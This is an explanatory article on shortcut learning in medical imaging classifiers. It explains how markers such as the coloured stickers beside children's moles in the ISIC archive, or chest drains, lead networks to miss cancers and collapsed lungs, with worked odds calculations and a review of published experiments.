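# Shortcut learning in medical imaging and false negatives caused by confounders on benign findings

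## What an image classifier learns and how its errors are counted

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model reaches right answers by relying on something that merely accompanies them. In medical imaging, the model is usually a classifier, a program that takes a picture of a mole or a chest and returns a diagnosis. If many training pictures of harmless moles contained some incidental object and the pictures of cancers did not, the classifier can learn to treat the object as a sign that a mole is harmless. It may then label a cancer beside the same object as benign, and a missed disease like this is called a false negative. Developers can overlook the problem even when they follow ordinary good practice, because of how they build and score these classifiers.

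### From labelled images to a probability

Developers start with images that each have a label, such as "benign" or "malignant". Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, write the classification task as estimating P(Y|X), the probability of a label Y given an image X.

Much of the research on shortcuts concerns two kinds of image. One is the dermoscopic image, a magnified photograph of the skin that dermatologists take through a lighted lens to show patterns of pigment too fine for the naked eye. The most reliable labels for these images come from biopsy, where a pathologist examines the tissue. But doctors biopsy only lesions that already look suspicious, as Castro and colleagues point out, so a collection with biopsy labels does not represent moles in general.

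Chest radiographs are X-ray images of the chest in which air-filled lungs appear dark and bone, fluid and metal appear pale. Hospitals produce large numbers of them. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained on 100,014 radiographs from 39,979 patients, all from a single public collection called CheXpert. Labels for radiographs can come from the radiologist's written report, which may draw on blood tests or other results that the image doesn't show.

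The classifier itself is a neural network with two parts. An encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, and a classification head turns the features into a probability for each diagnosis. At first the head's output is close to guesswork. Training corrects it by means of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network was on each image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image comes to

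loss = −log(p),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the true label. If the lesion is a melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, and the network gave "malignant" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. After each batch of images, the training program adjusts the network's internal weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the average loss, and it repeats this many thousands of times.

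The formula contains only a probability and a label. It has no term for where in the image the evidence came from, so a pattern in the corner of the photograph lowers the loss just as well as a pattern in the mole, provided that it predicts the label. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) write in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* that algorithms "will use whatever signals are available" to do well on the dataset. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), networks tend to pick up the feature that is easier to learn, or the one that varies less from image to image. This can favour an incidental pattern such as a sticker, because stickers look much alike while melanomas vary in shape and colour.

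### The threshold and the two errors

A probability is not yet a decision. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the classifier then calls every lesion at or above it malignant and every lesion below it benign. Suppose that a classifier reads 1,000 skin lesions, of which 100 are melanomas and 900 are benign. With invented but plausible numbers, the results at two different thresholds could look like this:

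| Threshold | Melanomas called malignant (true positives) | Melanomas called benign (false negatives) | Benign lesions called malignant (false positives) | Benign lesions called benign (true negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 30 | 45 | 855 |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 135 | 765 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of benign cases that it does not flag. At the higher threshold, sensitivity is 70% (70 out of 100) and specificity is 95% (855 out of 900). Lowering the threshold to 10% raises sensitivity to 90% and cuts specificity to 85%, so the clinic finds 20 more melanomas but has 90 more false alarms. The classifier is the same in both rows. Reducing both errors together would require a classifier that separates the two groups better, since no choice of threshold can do it.

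Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) regard the choice of threshold as a medical question in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to operate extensively when the estimated risk reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Even the highest is below 50%, because missing a cancer is typically worse than operating extensively without need.

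Prevalence is the share of cases in a group that have the disease, here 10%. At this prevalence, plain accuracy is a poor guide because a program that labelled all 1,000 lesions benign would be right 90% of the time and miss every melanoma. Prevalence also affects the mix of errors a clinic sees. If the classifier were used at the same 10% threshold in a place where only 10 lesions in 1,000 are melanomas, and its sensitivity and specificity held, it would miss one melanoma and raise about 150 false alarms.

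A classifier's error rates on one dataset may well not hold on another. Kelly and colleagues cite a system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs whose specificity, at one fixed threshold, ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

The usual score that does not depend on a threshold is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women whose data were not used to develop it.

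The AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so it can stay high even when there are many false negatives. Van Calster and colleagues show this by dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC does not change, but every woman now falls below the 10% threshold, including those who almost certainly have cancer.

### Shortcuts and markers

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut: a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In a medical classifier, a shortcut is a rule that works on the training and test images but relies on something other than the disease, called the marker.

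The best-known example is a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining the outputs of classifiers, describes how researchers trained it on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a pale background at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. Snow was the marker, and "snow means wolf" was the shortcut. The researchers built the bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice, although the story is often retold as the discovery of an embarrassing flaw (Kelly and colleagues come close to this). The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were on a husky in snow and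 a wolf without snow. Ten of the students said they trusted the classifier.

A classifier can learn to predict a diagnosis from features of a medical image that are not signs of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgeons' skin markings, chest drains and the letters that show left and right on an X-ray. The coloured patches in some photographs of harmless moles are another example. Other such features are invisible to a human reader. Hospital wards see different illnesses and use different machines and settings, and Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, argue that a network can detect the resulting differences in the image signal and use them in place of signs of disease.

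### Two meanings of "confounder"

Papers on this subject often call such markers confounders, which causes some confusion because the word already had a stricter meaning in causal analysis. There, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them tend to occur together even though neither affects the other. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on bias in medical imaging datasets, gives the example of ageing, which can cause both deafness and bladder cancer. For a classifier, the two things would be a feature of the image and the label. Age can confound these too, because it alters how bones look on a radiograph and raises the risk of many diseases. Holding a common cause fixed, for example by comparing only patients of the same age, removes the association it produced.

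In its looser sense, "confounder" means any marker that is statistically tied to the diagnosis in the data. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) treats "confounding factors or shortcuts" as one category, which includes scanner models and acquisition protocols. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping "confounder" for common causes and saying "shortcut" otherwise. That seems sensible, but the advice is not widely followed. Müller and Berens draw a causal diagram in which a confounder influences two labels, but in their chest X-ray experiment, where the labels are fluid around the lung and the patient's sex, they call sex itself the confounder. In most work on skin lesions and radiographs, a reader should assume the looser sense unless the paper includes a causal diagram.

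A chest drain can be a shortcut without being a confounder in the strict sense. A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse, and doctors may treat it by putting a tube through the chest wall to let the air out. The tube is an effect of the disease, so adjusting for every common cause in the dataset would not remove this shortcut. The causal diagram in *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026), which three pulmonologists reviewed, has arrows in both directions between pneumothorax and "support devices", because inserting a catheter into a central vein can itself cause a pneumothorax. For the drain alone, the relevant arrow runs from disease to device. A classifier can predict a cause from its effect quite well as long as the effect reliably follows, but it fails on patients who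 have not been treated yet.

### Why a random split hides the shortcut

Developers test their classifiers on images the network has never seen. The standard procedure, as Castro and colleagues describe it, divides one labelled collection into a training set, a validation set for monitoring progress, and a test set that is not used until the end. The division is commonly random. This procedure guards well against memorisation of the training images but not against shortcuts.

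A collection of 5,000 skin images might contain 4,000 benign and 1,000 malignant images, with a coloured patch in 1,200 of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. If developers set aside a random fifth for testing, the test set will hold about 800 benign images, about 240 of them with a patch, and about 200 malignant images, all without. The rule "patch means benign" will be right on every test image with a patch. Only a melanoma beside a patch would expose the rule's error, and the test set has none because the collection has none. A bigger collection gathered in the same way would lack them too. Cross-validation, in which developers rotate the test role through different portions of the data, has the same problem because, as Ong Ly and colleagues note, the bias from data collection spreads equally over all the portions.

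Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matched shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the objects were rather than what they looked like. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures of the same kind cannot show which one the network learned.

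Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained ten classifiers to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest radiographs, strengthening an artificial link between effusion and the view from one classifier to the next. The view is whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back, as is usual for patients lying down, or from back to front, as for patients standing up. The researchers then used an image generator to redraw each radiograph in the opposite view and counted how often the diagnosis changed. It changed for 11% of images when there was no artificial link and for 47% when the link was strongest. The 11% presumably reflects imperfect redrawing and borderline cases, so the increase above it is the evidence that the classifiers relied on the view. AUC on real images, the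 usual score, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 throughout and so reflected little of this reliance.

External validation means testing a model on patients from another place or time. Kelly and colleagues cite a review that found only 6% of 516 published studies of diagnostic imaging algorithms had done this. When Ong Ly and colleagues did it with models for X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and clinical notes, the average AUC fell from 0.87 on the original data to 0.68 on outside data. They attribute the fall to shortcuts in how hospitals acquire data, though differences in patients and labelling habits could account for some of it.

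Testing a classifier on external data reveals a shortcut only if the marker it relies on is related to the disease differently there. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the same shortcut may work in both internal and external data, so a classifier can pass both tests without having learned much about the disease.

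## How a marker on benign images turns into a missed cancer

A marker found mostly on benign images causes a false negative when it lowers a classifier's estimated probability of cancer for a melanoma image below the decision threshold. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the drop for an ideal classifier, one that gives the marker exactly as much weight as the training images justify. Real networks can give it less or more.

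### The calculation in odds

The calculation is easier with odds than with probabilities. The odds of malignancy are the probability that a lesion is malignant divided by the probability that it is benign, so a probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the share of malignant lesions that show the evidence divided by the share of benign lesions that show it. If 60% of melanomas and 15% of benign moles had an irregular border (invented figures), the ratio would be 4, and seeing one would multiply the odds of malignancy by 4. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of 1 does not change them.

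For a photograph that shows a lesion and a marker, the rule is:

odds of malignancy given lesion and marker = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the lesion's appearance × likelihood ratio of the marker

The prior odds come from the prevalence, so with 100 melanomas and 900 benign lesions they are 1 to 9. The first two factors together give the odds a reader would reach from the lesion alone, and the third adjusts those odds for the marker.

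Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that appearance and marker are independent given the diagnosis, meaning that benign lesions with the marker look on average like benign lesions without it, and likewise for malignant lesions. This assumption can fail, and the effect then depends on which lesions have the marker.

A neural network can easily do this multiplication. For a two-way diagnosis, the last layer of a typical classification head adds up weighted features to give the logarithm of the odds. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the underlying number, so one negative weight on a "marker present" feature is enough to cut the odds by the same factor for every lesion with a marker.

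### A marker that a few cancers share

Suppose a marker appears on 46% of the benign training images and 5% of the malignant ones. Its likelihood ratio for malignancy is 0.05/0.46, or 0.109. A lesion with a 0.80 probability of malignancy, based on its appearance and the prevalence, has odds of 4. The marker reduces these odds to 4 × 0.109 = 0.43, which is a probability of 0.30. At a threshold of 0.4, counting the marker changes the classification from malignant to benign. A lesion beside the marker would need a probability of at least 0.86 from its appearance and the prevalence to be classified as malignant.

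The calculation correctly describes the training images. Among 1,000 lesions with 100 melanomas, the marker would be beside 5 melanomas and 414 benign lesions. So 1.2% of the lesions with the marker are malignant, against 16% of those without it, and treating the two groups differently is statistically justified. The classifier becomes unreliable in a clinic where the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis. If the staff there put the same sticker beside every lesion before photographing it, the sticker's true likelihood ratio is 1 and the lesion's probability of melanoma should be 0.80, but the classifier still multiplies the odds by 0.109.

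The drop shrinks as the marker becomes more evenly distributed between benign and malignant images. If 20% of malignant training images had the marker, the same lesion's score would fall only to 0.63, and at 46% it would not fall at all. Müller and Berens found that trained networks' reliance on a shortcut similarly depended on how strongly the training data linked the marker to the diagnosis.

### A marker that no cancer shares

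In the ISIC archive, the public collection on which many skin cancer classifiers are trained, the imbalance was much more extreme. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, retrieved 21,804 images from it, some of which contained elliptical coloured patches used for colour calibration. The counts were as follows:

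| | With a patch | Without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,973 | 10,325 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,506 |

The 2,506 images are too few to show that a lesion beside a patch has no chance of being malignant, whatever it looks like. The zero count would imply this if taken literally, because it gives the patch a likelihood ratio of zero. A common statistical remedy is to add half a count to the empty cell.

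Consider a lesion that an ideal classifier scores at 0.90 in a photograph with no patch. The missing patch has already raised this score a little, because every malignant image lacks a patch while only 54% of benign images do. Adding a patch therefore takes away that small boost as well as bringing in the evidence for "benign". The combined effect is the odds of a patch among malignant images divided by the odds of a patch among benign ones:

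(0.5 / 2,506) ÷ (8,973 / 10,325) ≈ 0.00023

The original odds are 0.90/0.10 = 9. Multiplied by 0.00023 they become 0.0021, so the probability of malignancy falls from 90% to about 0.2%. (If 0.90 had been the probability from the lesion and prevalence alone, as in the milder example, the result would be about 0.4%.)

The conclusion hardly depends on the half count, which is only a convention. Zero patches in 2,506 malignant images is also compatible with a true rate of around 0.12%, and at that more cautious rate the lesion's probability would still fall to 1.2%. With the half count, a lesion would need a score of about 0.9997 without the patch to stay above a threshold of 0.4 with it, and hardly any real lesion looks that malignant.

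### How real networks depart from the ideal

In trained networks, the predicted probability of malignancy usually falls less than in this calculation, where it drops almost to zero. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into malignant test images, it fell by about 0.46 on average, which is still enough to turn most correct diagnoses into misses.

One reason is that the loss falls very little once a network is already confident. Lowering the probability of malignancy for a benign image from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.59, but lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the loss by only 0.009. Training therefore slows down long before the network has learned the full factor of 0.00023, and developers normally stop after a limited number of passes through the data. Nauta and colleagues made ten passes at a low learning rate and adjusted only the last layers of a network already trained on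 ordinary photographs.

The data also depart from the independence assumption. Nauta and colleagues suspected that the patches tended to appear with "easier" benign lesions, which look plainly harmless. When they digitally replaced the patches with skin, the classifier labeled 78.8% of those lesions benign, compared with only 53.7% of the benign lesions that had never had a patch. The two groups evidently differ in more than the patch, though traces of the digital replacement could also have influenced the result.

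If patches do accompany easy lesions, they are less common beside suspicious-looking benign lesions, which are the ones that matter for telling a cancer from a false alarm. In the milder example, suppose that only 20% of suspicious-looking benign lesions had the marker, instead of 46%, and that the malignant share stayed at 5%. The correct ratio for a suspicious lesion would then be 0.25, and the lesion at 0.80 would drop to 0.50, still above the threshold. A classifier that applied the average ratio of 0.109 would miss it because it gave the marker more weight than its own training data justified.

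The opposite can happen too. If 70% of the suspicious benign lesions had the marker, perhaps because doctors had used it on the moles that worried them, the correct ratio would be 0.07 and the lesion's probability of malignancy would fall to 0.22. A network with many layers can in principle learn a different ratio for each kind of lesion. But it needs enough examples of each combination, and these collections lack malignant images with the marker.

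### Four routes to an error

The markers discussed so far are benign-class markers, which appear mostly or only on benign or healthy training images. Disease-class markers appear mostly or only on images that show the disease, as chest drains do with collapsed lungs. Both types can cause errors when present and when absent, because a classifier that has learned to associate a marker with one class also treats its absence as evidence against that class.

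The table shows all four combinations at a threshold of 0.4. The benign-class marker follows the milder example, appearing on 46% of benign images and 5% of malignant ones. The disease-class marker is a chest drain, which is supposed to appear on 80% of films with a collapsed lung and 5% of films without one. The 5% for drains is an assumption, set low but above zero because healthy people seldom have a chest drain but patients with other conditions sometimes do.

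| Marker | Patient | Odds multiplied by | Example of the change in probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign-class marker present | Has cancer | 0.05/0.46 = 0.11 | 0.80 to 0.30 | Missed cancer |
| Benign-class marker absent | Has a benign lesion | 0.95/0.54 = 1.76 | 0.30 to 0.43 | False alarm |
| Disease-class marker present | Does not have the disease | 0.80/0.05 = 16 | 0.10 to 0.64 | False alarm |
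| Disease-class marker absent | Has the disease | 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 | 0.70 to 0.33 | Missed disease |

In the last row, the film shows signs of a collapsed lung but no drain. Based on the lungs alone, the probability of a collapsed lung is 0.70, so the odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. A drain is missing from 20% of the diseased films and 95% of the others, so its absence multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. The new odds are 0.49, or a probability of 0.33, and the classifier labels the film as having no collapsed lung.

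A model can thus miss a cancer because the image contains a sticker, or miss a collapsed lung because the film shows no drain. A benign-class marker is most dangerous when it almost never appears with the disease, even if only a modest share of benign images have it. A missing disease-class marker does serious damage only if nearly every diseased training image had the marker. If drains were on 95% of the diseased films instead of 80%, the factor for a missing drain would fall from 0.21 to 0.05, and the film at 0.70 would drop to 0.11.

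The misses also affect different numbers of patients. A marker on benign images can hide a cancer only when both appear in the same image, and how often that happens depends on the clinic's habits. The absence of a chest drain affects every untreated patient with a collapsed lung, the patients a detection program is supposed to help.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe these errors as a problem of calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. They argue that ordinary training matches the scores in each marker group to that group's share of disease in the training set. Their formula for adjusting a score from one prevalence to another is the same multiplication of odds. On test films where drains and collapsed lungs were no longer linked, one of their classifiers was overconfident about disease when a drain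 was present and underconfident when there was none, as expected from the last two rows of the table.

### Why the marker lowers the loss

A classifier that can recognise a melanoma can still rely on a marker such as a sticker, even when the lesion is in the picture.

But the loss falls with any improvement in the probabilities, even on images that the classifier already gets right. Suppose, for simplicity, that the classifier gives every benign lesion in the milder example a probability of malignancy of 0.20 and every melanoma 0.80. All 1,000 diagnoses are then correct at a threshold of 0.4. If the classifier now multiplies the odds of malignancy by 0.109 wherever the marker appears and changes nothing else, the loss falls by 0.20 for each of the 414 benign lesions with the marker, a total of 81. It rises by 0.97 for each of the 5 melanomas with the marker, a total of about 5. Training therefore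 strongly favours the change, although it introduces five false negatives and corrects no errors. With the ISIC counts, the change would not raise the loss or add false negatives, because no malignant image has a patch.

The ISIC counts show that the patch alone can lower a program's loss. A program that predicted the overall share of malignant lesions, 11.5%, for every image would have an average loss of 0.357. A program given only whether each image had a patch could predict 0% for images with one and 19.5% for the rest. Its average loss would be 0.291, nearly a fifth lower.

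### Why the marker is easy to learn

Even when a marker is useful, a network may rely on signs of the disease instead. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks prefer easy features, and that what counts as easy depends on the combination of network design, data, loss and training procedure. In their experiment with stars and moons, for example, a convolutional network, the type commonly used in image analysis, could not have used position as a shortcut, because it applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. It could still use a coloured sticker as a shortcut, because those detectors can pick up the sticker wherever it appears.

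*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another experiment from 2020, by Shah and colleagues, in which the preference was complete. One half of every training image was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other was a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the answer. The networks used only the digit. Replacing the car with a truck did not change the output, and larger networks, ensembles and several other standard techniques did not help.

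In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested whether the relative difficulty of the two features decides the outcome. They estimated difficulty by "prediction depth", the number of layers a network needs before its answer for an image settles. In each test image, they placed one picture above another, with the bottom one as the intended feature and the top one as the marker. Both predicted the label perfectly in training. After training, they blanked out the top picture to see how well the network performed without it.

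Murali and colleagues trained two networks to tell coats from dresses in images that also contained a marker. Both scored above 99% on ordinary test images, which still had the marker. When the marker was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than clothing, the network still scored 99% without it. When the marker was a handwritten digit, which is easier to classify than clothing, accuracy without it fell to 51%, no better than guessing. They concluded that a marker does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended feature.

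Their closest equivalent to a sticker was a small white square that appeared with only one of the two classes. The intended feature was a handwritten digit, which is very easy to recognise. Accuracy without the marker averaged 69% but varied by about 20 percentage points from run to run, so chance in training also affects how much a network relies on such a marker. Melanomas are much harder to recognise than digits, so a network trained to detect them would probably rely on the marker even more.

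A network can prefer a marker even when another feature predicts the label more reliably. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's "predictivity", how reliably it indicates the label, from its "availability", how easily a network can extract it. In one test, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each helped predict the label. When the two colours were equally reliable, the network relied more on the colour of the larger shape. When the circle was large enough, the network relied more on its colour even if the square's colour was more reliable.

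Hermann and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from land birds. The bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much further than it would have for a statistically optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour made the background less conspicuous and improved the results. The damage from a marker can therefore exceed what the calculation in odds predicts. A network may rely on a very conspicuous marker more than the training data justify, even when the marker is rather weakly linked to the diagnosis.

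Coloured patches are large, bright and uniform, so they should be highly available in this sense. This is an inference from Hermann and colleagues' results on images of birds and circles, as they did not measure availability on images of skin.

### Why easy features come first

The order in which a network learns matters because early learning affects what remains to be learned. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how networks develop during training, Refinetti and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks first learn differences between the average images of the classes, then how pixels vary together, and only later subtler patterns. A patch on nearly half of the benign images changes the average benign image directly. Because melanomas vary more, much of their irregular pigment presumably disappears in the average. *Position* cautions that networks may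 favour patterns because they are frequent rather than because they are simple, and that simple patterns may happen to be common in the data people collect. This distinction matters little for patches, which are both simple and common.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a mathematical account. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that makes the training of very wide networks simple enough to solve. It splits what a network learns into separate components, each with its own number λ that sets how fast the network learns it. After training for a time t with learning rate η, the error that remains in a component is

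remaining error = initial error × e^(−ηλt)

If the marker's λ is ten times the lesion's, 63% of the lesion's error remains when 99% of the marker's error has gone. Lim and colleagues proved, for simplified networks, that the components with the largest λ match the largest groups of training images. They then tested this on handwritten digits, with a small patch in the corner of 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones, and found that the fastest components concentrated on the patch.

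The larger groups also keep more influence after training ends. In a simple case of their formula, a group that makes up a share π of the training set gets a weight of π/(1 + π). This case assumes that the groups are equally distinct and that images vary as much within a group as the groups differ from the centre. With the patched digits, low digits with a patch make up 47.5% of the images and get a weight of 0.32. Low digits without a patch make up 2.5% and get 0.024, about a thirteenth as much. The weights differ because images vary within each group, and they would be almost equal if the images in each group were nearly identical. Medical images vary widely within each diagnosis, which suggests the exceptions to a shortcut will have little influence unless there are many of them.

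Researchers have seen this early learning in medical networks too. Murali and colleagues, whose experiments included medical images, found that harmful markers became visible in the behaviour of the early layers within two passes through the training data. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared networks trained on almost identical medical datasets, one with an artificial marker on every diseased image and one without. The network was overconfident from its first layers when the marker was faint noise over the whole image, but only in later layers when the marker was confined to one spot, probably because a localised object takes more processing to recognise. A scanner's noise pattern may therefore be even easier for a network to learn than a sticker.

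### Why the lesion does not catch up

Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A network that learned the marker first could in theory still learn the lesion equally well and then rely on the marker less, but this loss makes that less likely.

For a benign image, the loss produces a correction to the log odds proportional to the probability of malignancy that the network currently gives. An image at 0.5 therefore produces a correction fifty times as large as one at 0.01. Once the network has learned to associate patches with benign images, it gives images with patches a probability near 0.01. These images then contribute almost nothing more to training, so the network learns little from the moles in them. In the ISIC data, that would affect 8,973 images, close to half of the benign ones. Geirhos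 and colleagues mention a parallel called blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food may fail to learn that a second signal predicts it just as well.

The experiment with digits and cars is only partly comparable to benign-class markers. In that experiment, the digit was enough to classify every image, so the network could ignore everything else. A patch is enough only for the images that contain one. To classify the other 10,325 benign images and all 2,506 malignant ones, the network has to learn something about lesions, or at least find another marker. It may end up recognising melanomas reasonably well in photographs without patches but very badly in photographs with them.

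More data of the same kind does not reliably solve the problem. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length has two parts, the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. The first part is fixed, and the second grows with the number of images. A complicated but more accurate rule therefore becomes worthwhile only beyond a certain number of images:

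images needed = extra bits to describe the complicated rule ÷ bits saved per image

If a rule for reading lesions took 5,000 more bits to describe than a rule about patches but saved 0.1 bits per image (again, invented figures), it would give a shorter total description only after 50,000 images. This alone can make a network prefer the simple shortcut when the medical dataset is small. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits and found that networks switched from one feature to another much as it predicted.

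Their theory also covers a case in which more data makes things worse. Some markers are complicated but informative, such as a large set of watermarks that reveal where an image came from. The network starts to use them only when there are enough training images for the gain in prediction to outweigh the added complexity. As the number of images grows without limit, the network learns the rule that best predicts the training labels from all the available clues. If no malignant image in the collection has a patch, that rule combines the lesion with the patch, and it gives a melanoma beside a patch a probability of malignancy close to zero.

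## Coloured patches beside harmless moles

The coloured patches in the ISIC archive are probably the most thoroughly studied benign-class marker in medical imaging. Researchers have painted them out of photographs of harmless moles, pasted them beside cancers, and retrained networks on images without them. The patches can be traced to a particular study, and their origin affects how to interpret the results.

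### Stickers from a study of schoolchildren

Researchers who work with the archive do not agree on what the patches are. Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, whose download code later groups reused, switch between "patches" and "band-aids". Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, a paper about describing images in words, link the patches to a single source. They write that the patched images are the archive's collection from SONIC, the Study of Nevi in Children. (A nevus is a mole.)

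*Clinical and dermoscopic stability and volatility of melanocytic nevi*, a paper from the SONIC study, describes the coloured patches. Scope, Dusza and colleagues photographed the backs of 443 eleven-year-olds from the public schools of Framingham, Massachusetts, and photographed 366 of them again three years later. They took close-ups of up to four moles on each child: the largest on the upper back, the largest on the lower back, and one more from each area chosen at random. They stuck a colour-coded adhesive dot just below each chosen mole to help them find it again at the second visit and to calibrate colour and size in the wider photographs. Calling the dots "calibration charts" is therefore about half right, but calling them "band-aids" is wrong because they did not cover wounds.

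The image counts fit this origin. The ISIC Archive lists a 2015 collection of 9,251 images of benign moles in children. Nauta and colleagues found patches in 8,973 images, 97% of that total. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), a paper on repairing classifiers, reports 8,349 in a slightly smaller download. Scope and colleagues' two visits account for only about 2,000 close-ups, but the study later recruited more children and followed some to age 17. A few patches could come from elsewhere in the archive, but the great majority are almost certainly SONIC's dots.

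This also explains why no malignant image has a patch. Melanoma is rare in children, and the researchers chose moles by size or at random, regardless of whether they looked suspicious. Within the study, a patch could not indicate whether a mole was dangerous, because every chosen mole got one. The patches became informative only when the archive combined SONIC's photographs with collections from clinics, which include biopsied cancers. Taking part in SONIC was a common cause of the patch and the benign label, so it is a confounder even in the strict causal sense.

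The children's moles differ from the other lesions in several ways besides the sticker. They all come from children and, at least in the early years, all from the back. Scope and colleagues took the close-ups with one model of camera and lens. The labels also have a different basis. According to the archive's entry, the moles are benign on the evidence of "clinical assessment and/or no change on serial imaging", so the label does not depend on a biopsy.

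Children's moles also differ from adults' in their pigment patterns. In *Principles for Melanoma Diagnosis Learned From the Study of Nevi in Children*, Scope reports that 34% of the back moles in the cohort at age 11 had a globular pattern, made of small round clumps of pigment, and 11% had a reticular pattern, which looks like a net. Among people in their thirties, about 20% of moles on the trunk are globular and 61% are reticular. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise many SONIC photographs without using the sticker.

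### Two networks and two kinds of edited photograph

Nauta and colleagues trained only the classification head of a VGG16, a network design from 2014, on a random 80% of their 21,804 images and kept the rest for testing. They wanted to study a widely used kind of classifier and did not try to build an especially good one or a clinical product. They set the threshold at 0.4, below the usual 0.5, to catch more cancers.

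They then trained a second network of the same design on the same images, but with the patches removed by inpainting, in which a program fills a marked region of an image with pixels that fit the surroundings. The program had first been trained on pictures of celebrities' faces, so they gave it 25 further passes through skin images without patches to teach it to fill gaps with skin.

The program also needed an outline of each patch. Nauta and colleagues took these outlines from Rieger and colleagues, who had divided each photograph into regions of similar colour and selected those that differed strongly from a typical white skin tone. Some outlines missed the edge of the patch, and the program might have extended the leftover colour inwards and restored the patch. Nauta and colleagues therefore widened every outline before the program painted over the patches.

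For testing, they edited photographs in two ways. They painted the patches out of benign test images, and they pasted patches cut from benign images into photographs of cancers. Some pasted patches overlapped the lesion. They discarded those images by hand, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images. (They also ran the comparison with all the malignant images and saw no significant difference.)

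They summarised the effect of each edit with the mean absolute deviation,

MAD = (1/N) × Σ |P(after the edit) − P(before the edit)|,

where N is the number of images and P is the probability that the network gives to the true diagnosis. An MAD of 0.3 means that the edit moved the probability by 30 percentage points on average. The measure ignores direction, so they also counted how many images moved away from the correct diagnosis and how many crossed the threshold.

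| Test images | Original network: sensitivity | Original network: specificity | Retrained network: sensitivity | Retrained network: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.902 | 0.750 | 0.868 | 0.775 |
| All except those with patches | 0.902 | 0.537 | 0.868 | 0.586 |
| Benign, with patches | – | 0.999 | – | 0.999 |
| Benign, with patches painted out | – | 0.788 | – | 0.993 |
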